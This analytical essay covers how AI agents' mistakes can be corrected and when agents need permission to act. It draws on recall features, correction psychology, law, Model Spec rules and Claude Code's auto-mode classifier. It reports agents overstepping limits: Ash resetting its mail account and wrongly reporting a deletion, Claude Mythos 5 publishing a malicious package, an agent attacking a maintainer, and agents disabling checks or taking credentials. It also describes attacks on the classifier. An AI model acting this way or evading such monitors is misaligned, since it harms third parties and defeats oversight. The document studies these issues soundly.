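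An older version of recall ran in the Outlook program on the user's computer and worked only about half the time, according to Microsoft (2023). Advice based on that version may be too pessimistic about recalling messages sent to colleagues, though it is still right about messages sent to people outside the organization.

WhatsApp's "Delete for Everyone" works even when the sender and recipient don't belong to the same organisation. Which?, the British consumer organisation, reports that the sender has up to two days to use it and that the recipient then sees a note saying "This message was deleted". An older article in The News International repeats WhatsApp's warnings that recipients may see a message before it is deleted and that the sender isn't notified if the deletion fails. Some recipients who see the note will ask what the deleted message said.

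| Feature | When it works | Conditions and time limit | What the recipient may keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail undo send | Before sending | 5 to 30 seconds | Nothing |
| Outlook.com undo send | Before sending | 5 or 10 seconds, if turned on | Nothing |
| Exchange Online recall | After delivery | Same organisation; the service retries for up to 24 hours | Forwarded copies, copies on legal hold, whatever they read |
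| WhatsApp "Delete for Everyone" | After delivery | Up to two days after sending | A note about the deletion, whatever they read |

Exchange recall would not remove any of the 25 emails, because the customers are outside the company. If the agent had sent the list to 25 colleagues instead, recall would have removed it, at least from their mailboxes.

### Copies, knowledge and reliance

After somebody deletes a message, other copies may remain, people may still know what it said, and some of them may have acted on it, which lawyers call reliance.

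Even if the company could delete every copy of the email from all 25 mailboxes at 09:20, including the forwarded ones, customers who had read it would still remember some of the prices, or at least that lamps seemed cheap that morning. The three orders would also remain, because they are separate records in the company's own system.

Deleting the copies could make the orders harder to settle. A customer who ordered at $24 and then receives a bill for $40 will want to find the email. If it is gone, both sides would have to rely on memory, because the customer can't show what the company offered and the company can't show that the same mistake affected the whole list.

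The three orders show only the reliance on the wrong prices that the company can see. Another customer may have copied the prices into its own catalogue or turned down a rival supplier. If some of the prices were too high, a customer may have decided not to order, which would leave no trace in the company's system. The company would have to ask its customers to find out about such cases.

A deleted or recalled message can leave behind copies, false beliefs, and actions people took in reliance on it, and these need different remedies. Copies call for deletion, false beliefs call for a correction, and reliance usually calls for compensation.

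### Replacing a password

Sometimes you can make a copy worthless without deleting it. If an agent emails a password to the wrong person, the owner can change the password. The old one then no longer works, even if copies remain or the recipient remembers it.

Changing the password works because a password has value only as long as some service accepts it, and the owner can tell the service to stop. The change doesn't undo anything the recipient did before it. If the recipient logged in during the first ten minutes and downloaded a folder of contracts, they still have the contracts. The owner also has to change the password everywhere else they used it.

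If an agent reveals that an employee has epilepsy, the information matters because it is true, and nobody can replace it with a new diagnosis. The recipient can delete the email and promise to keep quiet, and the law may forbid the employer to act on the diagnosis. These measures limit what people do with the information, but they work only if the people who know it comply.

A lot of information falls between these extremes. The invented emails in the Jarvis test contained a bank account number, a social security number and medical details. A bank can close an account and open another, but the US government rarely issues a new social security number, and medical details can't be replaced. One leaked email can therefore need several responses, and changing the bank account shouldn't wait for a decision about the rest.

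### A secret that stayed in the mailbox

Another test in *Agents of Chaos* shows what can happen when an agent focuses on deleting a copy. The agent, Ash, belonged to one researcher. A second researcher, who had no authority over Ash, emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, she asked it to delete the email.

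Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it looked for other methods and suggested a "nuclear" option, resetting its whole email account. She approved this, and approved it again when Ash checked with her a second time. Ash then reset the account and reported that the secret was gone.

The reset had affected only the email set-up on Ash's own machine. The mailbox was on the servers of Proton, an email provider, and the owner found the message still there. The agent had lost its access to email, so it could no longer check the mailbox itself. The owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand, which was annoying because it had taken a long time to set up.

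The next day the owner asked Ash to post a summary of the previous day. Ash published a long account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and mentioned the secret. More people now knew there was a secret than before the attempt to erase it. According to Shapira and colleagues, another agent then falsely put Ash on a list of "arrests" for credential theft, which deleting the email could not have prevented.

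According to the study, Ash could have asked the researcher to change her password. That would have dealt with the copy on Proton's servers and anything in Ash's own notes, without any loss to the owner. The study was designed to find whether such failures can happen, so it doesn't measure how often they do. The test is still a useful warning about an agent's own report of a deletion, since the only reliable check came from a person who looked in the mailbox.

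### A package that ran on 15 systems

A published file spreads faster than an email to 25 people, because anybody can fetch it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into an invented company. The model was told it had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test environment and it did. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes.

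The package was public for roughly an hour before PyPI's automatic security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The removal prevented further downloads but did nothing for the systems that already had the package.

One of the 15 belonged to a security company, and the package obtained some of that company's credentials. The model used them to get into more of the company's systems, including a live database. This is the password problem again, except that the company didn't know it had anything to replace. Anthropic found the incident on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Three organisations had been affected, in separate incidents. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time of its report on 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

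Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that deliberately download new packages and run them in sealed-off environments to see whether they are dangerous. That is much better than reaching 15 ordinary businesses, though one of the environments evidently wasn't sealed well enough. The figure is a poor guide to how many systems a malicious package would reach in an hour if it had a name people were looking for.

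The removal also didn't stop the agent. It published three versions of the package in all and was preparing another malicious package when the session ran out of time. Anthropic at first described the incident as mainly an operational failure, but after further analysis concluded that the model had been reckless and had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet.

### How much a correction helps

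The company can't retrieve the wrong price list, but it can change what customers believe by emailing the right prices at 09:30. The next question is how well such a correction works, leaving aside who has permission to send it.

*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect* describes the standard psychology experiment on this effect. People read 10 to 15 statements about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early statement implies that carelessly stored flammable materials caused the fire, and a later one withdraws this. The participants then answer questions about the fire. Many still rely on the withdrawn cause, even when they can remember the correction, and warning people about the effect beforehand doesn't get rid of it.

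*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* summarises research showing that people who see a correction rely less on the false information than people who don't, but often more than people who never saw the false information. Psychologists call this remaining reliance the continued-influence effect.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, show that some effect remains, but their estimates of its size differ widely. In *Debunking*, Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017) combined 52 samples totaling 6,878 people and measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary.

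| Comparison | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| False information against none | 2.41 to 3.08 |
| Correction against no correction | 1.14 to 1.33 |
| Corrected false information against none | 0.75 to 1.06 |

By convention, anything above 0.8 counts as large, so on these figures a correction has a large effect but much of the misinformation's influence remains. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 people and found much less remaining influence. The correlation was 0.05, equivalent to about 0.1 standard deviations, and only just statistically significant. The difference may come from the choice of studies. It seems safe to say that some influence usually remains, but not to give a single figure for how much.

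The benefit of a correction can also fade. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* reports an experiment that scored how much people relied on false information, with or without a delay. Effect sizes were given as partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how much of the otherwise unexplained variation in the scores a factor accounts for. The effect of seeing a correction was 0.49 without a delay and 0.07 with one. The effect of the false information also fell, from 0.43 to 0.15, so people seem to have been forgetting both.

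The content of the false information also matters. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* describes a study in which corrections reduced the effect of positive and negative claims by about the same amount. The negative claims had affected people's attitudes more strongly to begin with, so some of their effect remained. If that applies to customers, an email that wrongly calls a lamp a fire risk would do more lasting damage than one that wrongly praises it.

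False claims about people may be different. *Did he or didn't he?* combines three experiments on how people judge someone after a false claim about them is withdrawn. It found no conclusive evidence that the claim still affected how likeable the person seemed or what participants inferred about them. The estimated effect on inferences was 0.25 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.52), which is compatible with no effect but also with a fairly substantial one.

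A price list is probably an easier case than a warehouse fire, because the company can replace the wrong figure with the right one, and customers can look it up when they order instead of relying on memory. The wrong figure may still influence them. A customer who has seen a lamp at $24 may find $40 expensive, though none of these experiments tested that. A better reason to hurry is that a customer who has already ordered needs more than a correction.

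### What the law does about copies

The law can't make anyone forget either, but it can require people to pass on a request for deletion or stop them from using what they have learned. A European set of rules and an American one show how this works.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers information about identifiable people. Suppose an agent publishes an employee's medical record on the company's website. If the employee has a right to erasure under Article 17(1), for instance because the company had no lawful basis for publishing the record, the company must erase it. Because the company made the record public, Article 17(2) also requires it to take reasonable steps to tell other organisations handling the data that the employee wants them to delete their links and copies. What counts as reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost.

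If the agent emailed the record to 25 people and the company then erases or corrects it, Article 19 requires the company to tell each recipient, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. That exception would be hard to claim with all 25 names in a mail log. If the employee asks who the recipients were, the company must tell her.

Both articles have gaps. Article 17(3) makes exceptions to erasure, including for freedom of expression, legal obligations, some public health purposes and research, and legal claims, so a newspaper that reported on the leak might be able to keep its copy. Article 19 applies when a company erases, corrects or restricts data. If an employer's only mistake was to email a medical record, it may have good reason to keep the record itself, and it is then less clear that Article 19 requires it to notify the recipients. The GDPR's separate rules on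 data breaches may still require it to tell the regulator and the employee. Neither article specifies what a recipient must do with the notice. An organisation may have its own duty to erase the data, but the GDPR doesn't cover an individual who keeps a copy for purely personal purposes.

American courts have a different concern. In a lawsuit, each side usually has to hand over relevant documents, but it may hold back confidential communications with its lawyers. This protection is called privilege, and disclosing a document can forfeit it. Suppose an agent is sending 4,000 documents to the other side in a federal case and includes a lawyer's frank assessment of the company's chances. Under Rule 502(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the company keeps the privilege if it meets three conditions:

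- The disclosure was inadvertent.
- The company took reasonable steps to prevent it.
- The company promptly took reasonable steps to put it right.

Under a related rule of civil procedure, Rule 26(b)(5)(B), once the company notifies the other side, that side must promptly return, destroy or set aside the document and any copies. It must not use or disclose the contents until the court has settled the claim of privilege. If it has already passed the document on, it must take reasonable steps to get it back. It may also give the document to the judge under seal and ask for a decision.

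These duties cover copies of the document and its use. The opposing lawyer who read the assessment still knows that the company expects to lose, and may hold out for a better settlement without mentioning the document. A court would find that very hard to detect.

The condition about prevention requires the company to have taken reasonable steps before the mistake. The official notes to Rule 502 say that using advanced software to screen documents for privilege may count as such a step, depending on the circumstances. They also say that a company needn't check everything again after handing it over, but must follow up obvious signs of a mistake. An agent might help the company meet the condition if the company had tested it on similar documents. The company would have a weaker case if it had given an untested agent access to its lawyers' files and let it send whatever it chose.

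Rule 502(b) applies only to disclosures made in federal proceedings or to federal offices and agencies. If the agent emailed the same assessment to 25 customers along with the price list, the company couldn't rely on this rule, and other law would determine whether it kept the privilege.

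## Why permission to act does not cover the correction

The company in the price-list example asked its agent to update a document and email the result to 40 customers. It didn't ask for an apology, a cancelled order or a deleted email. The agent may have the access it needs for all of these, but that doesn't settle whether it has permission. The argument that it doesn't goes like this:

1. An authorisation covers particular actions, on particular things, for a particular purpose.
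2. A correction is a new action, and it may differ from the authorised one in any of these respects.
3. Causing a problem doesn't enlarge an agent's authorisation.
4. So a correction that differs from what the principal authorised needs authority of its own.

An apology to the 25 customers would use the same tool and addresses as the price list, but its purpose would be to admit the company's mistake rather than to give prices. Deleting the sent emails would be a different kind of action, and cancelling the orders would affect records not mentioned in the task.

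Without the third premise, mistakes could enlarge an agent's permission, and the agent that made the most mistakes would have the widest permission. An agent that may edit one document could gain the right to email all the document's readers just by putting an error in it. The premise may still seem harsh, since the agent is only trying to put things right.

The conclusion leaves open where the authority to make the correction comes from. The principal can give it explicitly, or it may follow from a sensible reading of the original task. Most of the disagreement is about how much an agent may infer from the task.

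### What the law reads into a task

American agency law gives an agent fairly broad authority, which extends to acts that are necessary or incidental to the task. The company presumably wanted its customers to have the right prices. The customers don't have them yet, so sending the right prices looks incidental to the original job.

This argument is persuasive for small corrections. If the agent notices a typing error after the first email, and the company gave it the correct figure, it can reasonably fix the document and the 39 unsent emails. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise says a model should fill in missing details of a task by itself, while carefully controlling its effects on the outside world. It is less clear whether the agent can send a second email to the customer who received the typing error. Cancelling that customer's order goes well beyond updating a price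 list.

The law's test also depends on what the agent reasonably understands, and a mistake is a reason to doubt its understanding. If the agent misread the company's spreadsheet, it may also be wrong about the correct price. The error that makes a correction necessary can therefore weaken the agent's claim to implied authority to make it.

An old legal doctrine also allows an agent to go beyond their instructions in an emergency. In the classic case, a ship's captain whose cargo of fruit had started to rot could sell it at the nearest port if he couldn't reach the owner, although his job was to deliver it. Traditionally, the doctrine applies only if something unforeseen has happened, the agent has no practicable way to consult the principal, and the agent reasonably believes the action is necessary to save the principal from a substantial loss.

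An AI agent can usually message its principal in a second, so it will rarely be as cut off as a captain at sea. But a message at 3 am may get no reply until morning. Whether the agent could then rely on something like the emergency doctrine depends on what the principal stands to lose overnight. A leaked password to a customer database resembles the rotting fruit much more than a few orders at the wrong price do.

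### A duty to repair

People who cause harm generally have a moral duty to repair it, but that duty doesn't give them a right to use every means of doing so. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window ought to pay for a new one, but may not climb into the house and fit it while the neighbour is out. The same limit applies to the agent, even if it seems wrong to wait while customers act on its mistake.

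In the price-list case, the duty falls mainly on the company, which chose to use the agent and can decide whether to honour the wrong prices or offer something else. An agent that promises customers a discount makes that decision for the company, which then has to pay for the discount. Philosophers dispute whether an AI system can have moral duties, but a junior employee, who certainly has them, would not be entitled to make that decision either.

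The agent can tell the company straight away what it did, who was affected and what it proposes to do about it. It needs no new permission, because keeping the company informed is part of working for it. The agent should make sure that only the company can read the report, since posting it in a channel that customers can read would be another disclosure.

### OpenAI's rule on scope

In its October 2025 rules, OpenAI (2025) added "No exceptions apply" to the requirement that a model keep to its agreed scope. If a model couldn't finish a task within that scope, or could do much better with a wider one, it had to tell the user and ask for approval.

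In an example from the same document, a user is having difficulties with a peer. The model may suggest ways to approach the peer, but it may "in no circumstances" message the peer on its own to resolve the matter. A customer who received the wrong prices is in much the same position as that peer. The agent can draft an apology for the company, but the example counts against sending it unasked.

OpenAI put both this rule and a rule about minimising side effects at the "root" level, which neither users nor developers can override. When two root rules conflicted, the model was to default to inaction. Read literally, this means that an agent had to wait for approval before reducing a side effect if it could do so only by acting outside its scope.

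OpenAI has revised these rules more than once since then, including on 29 October 2026. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the control of side effects is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation. Users can explicitly override principles at that level.

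Even with more room for judgment, an agent shouldn't assume it has approval to fix its own mistakes. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a new passage saying that a model may consider what users would want on reflection, but shouldn't treat its prediction of their decision as a decision they have already made. So an agent that expects the company to approve an apology still has to ask. The new edition also tells models not to get around restrictions through delegation, which would rule out handing the apology to a sub-agent.

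Under a strict scope rule, an agent will sometimes leave harm in place that it could have repaired correctly. The case for accepting this is that the principal can't tell beforehand which unrequested repairs will be good, and an agent that has just made a mistake isn't well placed to judge.

### How auto mode judges permission

Anthropic has built a similar rule into software. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each risky action. In auto mode, a classifier, which is itself a language model, allows or blocks the action instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in this mode. An October update extended the planned change to most Claude apps.

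The company explains the design in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post:

- Reading files and editing files inside the project folder need no check.
- Other actions, such as shell commands and calls to outside services, go through a fast filter that errs towards blocking.
- If the filter flags an action, the classifier considers it again, this time reasoning step by step.
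- If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and has to find a safer way or ask the user.
- After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person has to take over.

The classifier treats what the user asked for as authorised, and anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. It treats "Can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction, so those words wouldn't authorise a repair.

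The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed those so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. This matters for corrections because an agent repairing its own mistake will nearly always have a plausible reason. Anthropic also checks tasks when an agent hands them to a sub-agent, because the first agent's instruction looks like a user request to the sub-agent, so an unauthorised task would appear authorised.

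Both posts describe cases of overreach inside the company, some of them adapted from its incident log.

| Task | What the agent tried | Why the task didn't cover it |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) | Deleting matching branches on the shared server | The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine |
| "Cancel my job" | Deleting the job with the most similar name | It could have been someone else's job |
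| A task interrupted by a login error | Searching for other credentials | Those credentials could have been for a different task |
| Uploading a report to an internal drive | Publishing it on a public code-sharing site when the upload failed | The user hadn't agreed to make it public |
| Releasing software that had failed a check | Trying again with the check turned off | It could have damaged systems that others share |
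| Setting up read-only access to billing | Granting full administrative control | The user had asked for much less |

In three of these cases, the agent was trying to get past a problem. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was likewise trying to fix a login problem. Repairs therefore deserve at least as much checking as the original task.

In the engineering post, Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls in a test on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. That percentage is rough because it represents only about nine actions.

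In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent overwrote the code's shared history. The classifier had in effect treated approval of the cleanup as approval of the overwrite, contrary to the first premise of the argument.

The newer figures come from other tests, so they don't show a trend. In August Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a large experiment. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. After Anthropic strengthened it in response, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the classifier is less likely to have only learned to recognise particular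 examples.

### When people stop reading the prompts

If every correction needs approval, people may approve corrections without reading them. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so a high approval rate isn't alarming in itself. Anthropic tested whether people would notice a harmful one by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know what the study was measuring, and the command never ran.

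| Who blocked the dangerous command | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode | 137 |
| Only auto mode | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic has an interest in the result, but neither fact easily explains a gap this large.

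Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The harm ratings also came from a language model.

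OpenAI raised the same concern in its 2025 rules, warning that if a scope is so narrow that users must confirm trivial actions, they may get into the habit of confirming everything.

This is a good objection to asking about each step, but it doesn't show that an agent can act without permission. A click from someone who didn't read the prompt is poor evidence of what they want, but it is better than no click. The agent can ask less often and cover more steps each time. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans contain more to disagree with, so the difference may not be entirely due to users paying more attention. Still, a company is more likely to read one plan covering the document, the emails and the orders than 30 separate prompts.

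Some users also keep certain decisions for themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health who set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his own coding but checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Both men are comfortable with an agent changing their own code unsupervised but want to see anything it sends to someone else. These are customer stories on Anthropic's website, so they don't show what most users do.

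### Six corrections compared

Whether an agent may correct something without asking depends on whose property the correction affects, who will see it, whether it destroys a record, and how much harm a delay would cause.

| Correction | Whose property | Who will see it | Destroys a record? | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the agent's own temporary file | The principal's | Nobody | Possibly | Almost none |
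| Restoring a private document | The principal's | The principal | Yes, unless someone keeps the wrong version | Usually small |
| Apologising to the 25 customers | None directly, but it speaks for the company | 25 outsiders | No | More orders at the wrong prices |
| Deleting the sent emails | The company's | Nobody at first | Yes | None |
| Cancelling three orders | The company's and the customers' | Three customers | Not if the system keeps cancelled orders | Small until the goods ship |
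| Disabling a leaked password | The account owner's | Everyone who uses the account | No | Possibly a break-in |

Permission for a task normally includes deleting temporary files the agent made for it, but the agent needs to be sure it made them. Anthropic lists an agent mistaking someone else's branch for its own among the causes of dangerous actions. If a file might help explain what went wrong, the agent should keep it as evidence.

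Restoring a private document is nearly as safe if nobody has edited it since and the agent keeps a copy of the wrong version, because the principal can then reverse the restoration in a minute. The danger is losing later edits, as can happen with a Git command that discards all changes since the last saved version. Auto mode's classifier now receives a list of unsaved changes before it decides whether to allow the command.

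The agent should ask before it apologises to the customers. The company might prefer to honour the prices, or to call its largest customer before writing to anyone. An apology could also admit a liability that the company would dispute. If the agent got the replacement prices wrong too, the customers would need a third email. Even if it got them right, the customers may be slow to forget the first price.

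Deleting the sent emails is the easiest correction to reject, because the customers would keep their copies, the company would lose its own record, and waiting would do no harm.

Cancelling the orders affects other people's agreements with the company. An accepted order may already be a binding contract. Whether a pricing mistake lets the company out of it is a legal question, and permission to update prices does not give the agent authority to decide it. If the goods are about to ship, pausing the shipment would let the company still choose whether to fill or cancel the orders. The pause is also a new action, but the company can reverse it by releasing the goods.

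A leaked password is the best case for acting without asking. Every minute of delay may let a stranger in, and the owner can issue a new password afterwards. If nobody answers and the account is the company's own, an agent with the power to disable the password probably should. But a live service might depend on the password, and disabling it could shut the service down. If the account belongs to a customer, the company can only warn the customer and disable whatever access the company controls.

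### An attack and two apologies

In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written that accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls the post an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The agent later published an apology.

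The agent used the name MJ Rathbun, and at first nobody knew who was running it. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder reports that the operator called the project a social experiment to test whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without human intervention. By this account, the operator did not commission the attack or read it before it was published. The operator also apologised to Shambaugh.

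If the account is true, nobody specifically authorised the attack, but the account is unverified and the operator has an obvious interest in it. Telling an agent to work without intervention does not authorise it to attack a maintainer, because doing so is neither necessary nor incidental to contributing code. The operator is still responsible in another sense, for giving an unsupervised agent the means to publish.

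It is less clear who authorised the agent's apology. Permission to contribute code hardly covers an apology any better than it covers an attack, though an apology is much less likely to hurt anyone. Shambaugh also couldn't tell whether any person backed the apology. An agent with an unknown operator can't commit anyone to removing the post or supervising the agent better. The operator's own apology needed no one else's permission and could include such commitments, although it is hard to hold an anonymous person to them.

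### When "stop" also means "don't clean up"

A stop command can withdraw permission for corrections as well as for the original task. When Summer Yue typed "Stop don't do anything", the instruction applied to restoring the deleted emails as much as to deleting more. She might have been glad to get the emails back, but she had just watched the agent ignore her instructions and had little reason to trust it with another task in the same inbox.

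An instruction narrower than "stop" may leave more permission in place. "Stop emailing customers" withdraws permission for the emails, but the agent could still correct a typing error in the document if the original task allowed it. A bare "stop" leaves unclear whether such corrections are still allowed, and the person who wrote it may not have thought about cleanup.

An agent told to stop should generally take that to include stopping repairs. If the user did want it to clean up, waiting usually adds a short delay and one more message. If the user wanted it to do nothing and it starts repairing things, it may make a second mistake while the user believes it has stopped. Its continued changes would also make it harder for the user to work out what happened. The agent can finish a file write if stopping partway would corrupt the file, then report what it did and suggest repairs.

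The leaked password is a difficult exception, because a delay can make the damage worse. Even so, an agent that has just been told to stop shouldn't decide for itself that the stop doesn't apply. The company can avoid the problem by specifying beforehand which actions the agent may take even after a stop.

### Permission given in advance

A principal can authorise particular remedies before the task begins. The agent then doesn't have to guess what the principal would want, and nobody has to answer a prompt in the middle of a crisis. For the price list, the company might write:

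| Remedy | When the agent may use it | Limits | After a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the document "under review" | It finds a price that differs from the company's source file | Keep the wrong version | Yes |
| Email a correction | A manager has confirmed the right prices | Approved wording, once, only to customers who received the wrong list | No |
| Pause an order | The customer ordered from the wrong list | 24 hours, and tell the sales team | No |
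| Disable a password | It has reached someone outside the company | Only passwords issued for this task, and tell the administrator | Yes |

Each remedy has its own authorisation, as the argument requires. This also answers much of the objection about delay. The emergency doctrine matters less too, because the company has anticipated the emergency.

A rough calculation can help the company decide what to include. Let h be the cost of each minute of waiting and t the number of minutes until somebody answers. Let p be the probability that the principal would have refused, and L the loss if the agent acts anyway. Acting without asking costs less on average if:

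**h × t > p × L**

In the price-list example, customers placed three orders in the 19 minutes after the first email went out, or about one every six minutes. Suppose each order costs the company $50 and a manager takes half an hour to reply. About five more orders would come in during the wait, costing $250. If there is a 20% chance that the company would have objected to the agent's wording, and a bad email costs $2,000 in lost goodwill, sending the correction at once costs 0.2 × $2,000 = $400 on average, so the agent should wait. If the company has approved the wording and the prices in advance, the chance of an objection might fall to 2% and the average cost to $40, which would make sending the correction at once the better choice.

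The formula helps a company decide what to permit, but it does not by itself give an agent any authority. The agent would have to estimate p, and an overconfident agent will estimate it too low.

Advance permission also tends to become too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules for shell commands, many of them broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode now ignores these broad rules. A rule like "fix any problems you cause" would also be too broad, because it doesn't specify an action, an object or a limit.

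Even with a precise list, someone has to decide when a remedy applies. If the agent decides whether a price is wrong, it may misread the source file again and mark a correct document as faulty. That mistake is tolerable for a label anyone can remove, but less so for an email to 25 customers, so under the table's rules a manager must confirm the prices first. The company also can't grant permission it doesn't have. It can let the agent pause an order in the company's own system, but not delete an email from a customer's mailbox.

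## Preparing for recovery before the action runs

Approving a remedy in advance helps only if the remedy works, and that often depends on what someone did before the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool that makes each change permanent before it reports back to the agent. Sending the database's rollback command afterwards had no effect, because no unfinished transaction remained. They could restore the old value only because they had saved it before the agent changed it.

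### Six measures

The simplest measure is to save a copy of whatever the agent is about to change. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, an organisation that wants to rely on such a copy must declare what it will save, how to restore it and how long it will keep it. The agent's software must confirm that the copy exists before the action runs. Without that confirmation, the scheme treats the action as having no copy. Restoring a file does not reverse a payment the agent made in the same task.

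The copy should be somewhere the agent can't delete it, unlike the backups that PocketOS's founder said were lost with the database. An agent can have a login that lets it add new backups but not remove or overwrite old ones. Old backups eventually have to be deleted, so someone else has to hold the login that can do that.

An agent can draft emails for a person to send. This is much safer if the agent's login can save drafts but can't send them, because a login restriction can't get lost when the software shortens the conversation, as Summer Yue's instruction to wait did.

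When a task needs irreversible steps, the agent can leave them until last, as Zhai and colleagues recommend. In one of their test scenarios, an agent planning an event spends its first eight steps searching for venues and drafting a budget and guest list. It doesn't send anyone a proposal until the ninth step, and it makes payments after that, so a user who changes their mind during the first eight steps has nothing to retract. Some tasks don't allow this order, for example when a hotel wants a deposit before it will confirm the date that goes on the invitations.

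The agent's software should also keep a log of outside effects, like the one *ACRFence* proposes. It should make one entry before the action and another when the outside service confirms it. If only the first entry exists, the action is unconfirmed and someone needs to check what happened. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between tasks, proposes adding a reference to the records that led to the action. A company that later finds a spreadsheet was wrong can then look up every action that relied on it.

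The last measure is to write a compensating action for each tool before an agent uses it. Developers of tools for the Model Context Protocol can attach hints that a tool only reads, may destroy something or reaches outside systems, but the hints don't specify how to undo the tool's effects. Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints with their own labels for 481 tools. For 61 of them, the hints and labels disagreed on whether the agent had to ask before using the tool. Under the hints, the agent could have used 20 of these tools without asking, although the researchers' labels required it to ask. Their labels are drafts, so some of the hints may be more accurate.

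A compensating action also needs testing. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table with automatic numbering. Deleting the table left behind an empty internal table that hadn't been there before. The leftover table is harmless in most cases, but a developer who described the deletion as an exact undo would be wrong.

### The price list with these measures

Each measure would have dealt with a different part of the price-list mistake.

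| Measure | What it would have changed | What it would have left |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the document before and after the agent's edit | The company could correct the prices and keep the colleague's paragraph | All 25 emails and three orders |
| Protecting the backups | Nothing, since the agent deleted nothing | Everything |
| Drafting the list and the emails | No wrong prices anywhere, if the reviewer spots them | Wrong prices for all 40 customers, if the reviewer doesn't |
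| Holding the emails until 09:10 | No emails and no orders, if someone notices the error in the document | Wrong prices in the document until someone corrects it |
| Recording each email | An immediate list of the 25 recipients and the prices each received | The emails themselves |
| Preparing a correction and a way to pause orders | Perhaps some of the three orders | Whatever customers remember or have already done |

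Drafting the messages for a manager to review could have made things worse. The original run reached only 25 of the 40 customers because somebody stopped it partway. If a manager had glanced at the drafts and sent all 40 at once, nobody would have had time to stop them. Review is worthwhile only if the reviewer compares the prices with a reliable source.

Whether the hold works depends on how people found the error. If someone noticed it while reading the document, holding the emails until 09:10 would have kept all 25 from going out. If a customer had replied to ask why lamps were so cheap, the hold would only have meant finding the error later. To allow for that, the company could email one customer first and wait ten minutes before emailing the other 39. If the first customer reported an error in time, it would reach one customer instead of 25.

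I would combine saved copies, a hold with one trial email and a log of recipients.

These preparations take little work here, and together they help with restoring the document, correcting the emails and finding out who received what. The prepared correction is still useful if nobody spots an error until all 40 emails have gone out.

### Deciding when the agent must ask

OpenAI's "scope of autonomy" left users and models to agree on which actions should require approval first. Waghmare and Sufi suggest basing that decision on how far each action can be undone. Under their scheme, an agent may act freely if the action has no external effects. If the change is restorable, the agent may act and then notify the principal. It must ask before taking a compensable action unless it has a pre-approved budget, and it must ask every time if recovery would be hard. It may never take an irreversible action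 on its own.

Their software also has a session guard, which checks what the agent has done so far. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every later action that could carry data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes opening a web page, because the address can contain private information.

The researchers applied several rules to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and counted where each rule would have paused the agent. In 949 runs, testers had planted hostile instructions for the agent to find. The attack succeeded in 47 of those runs, and the researchers could trace 29 of the 47 successes to a particular action.

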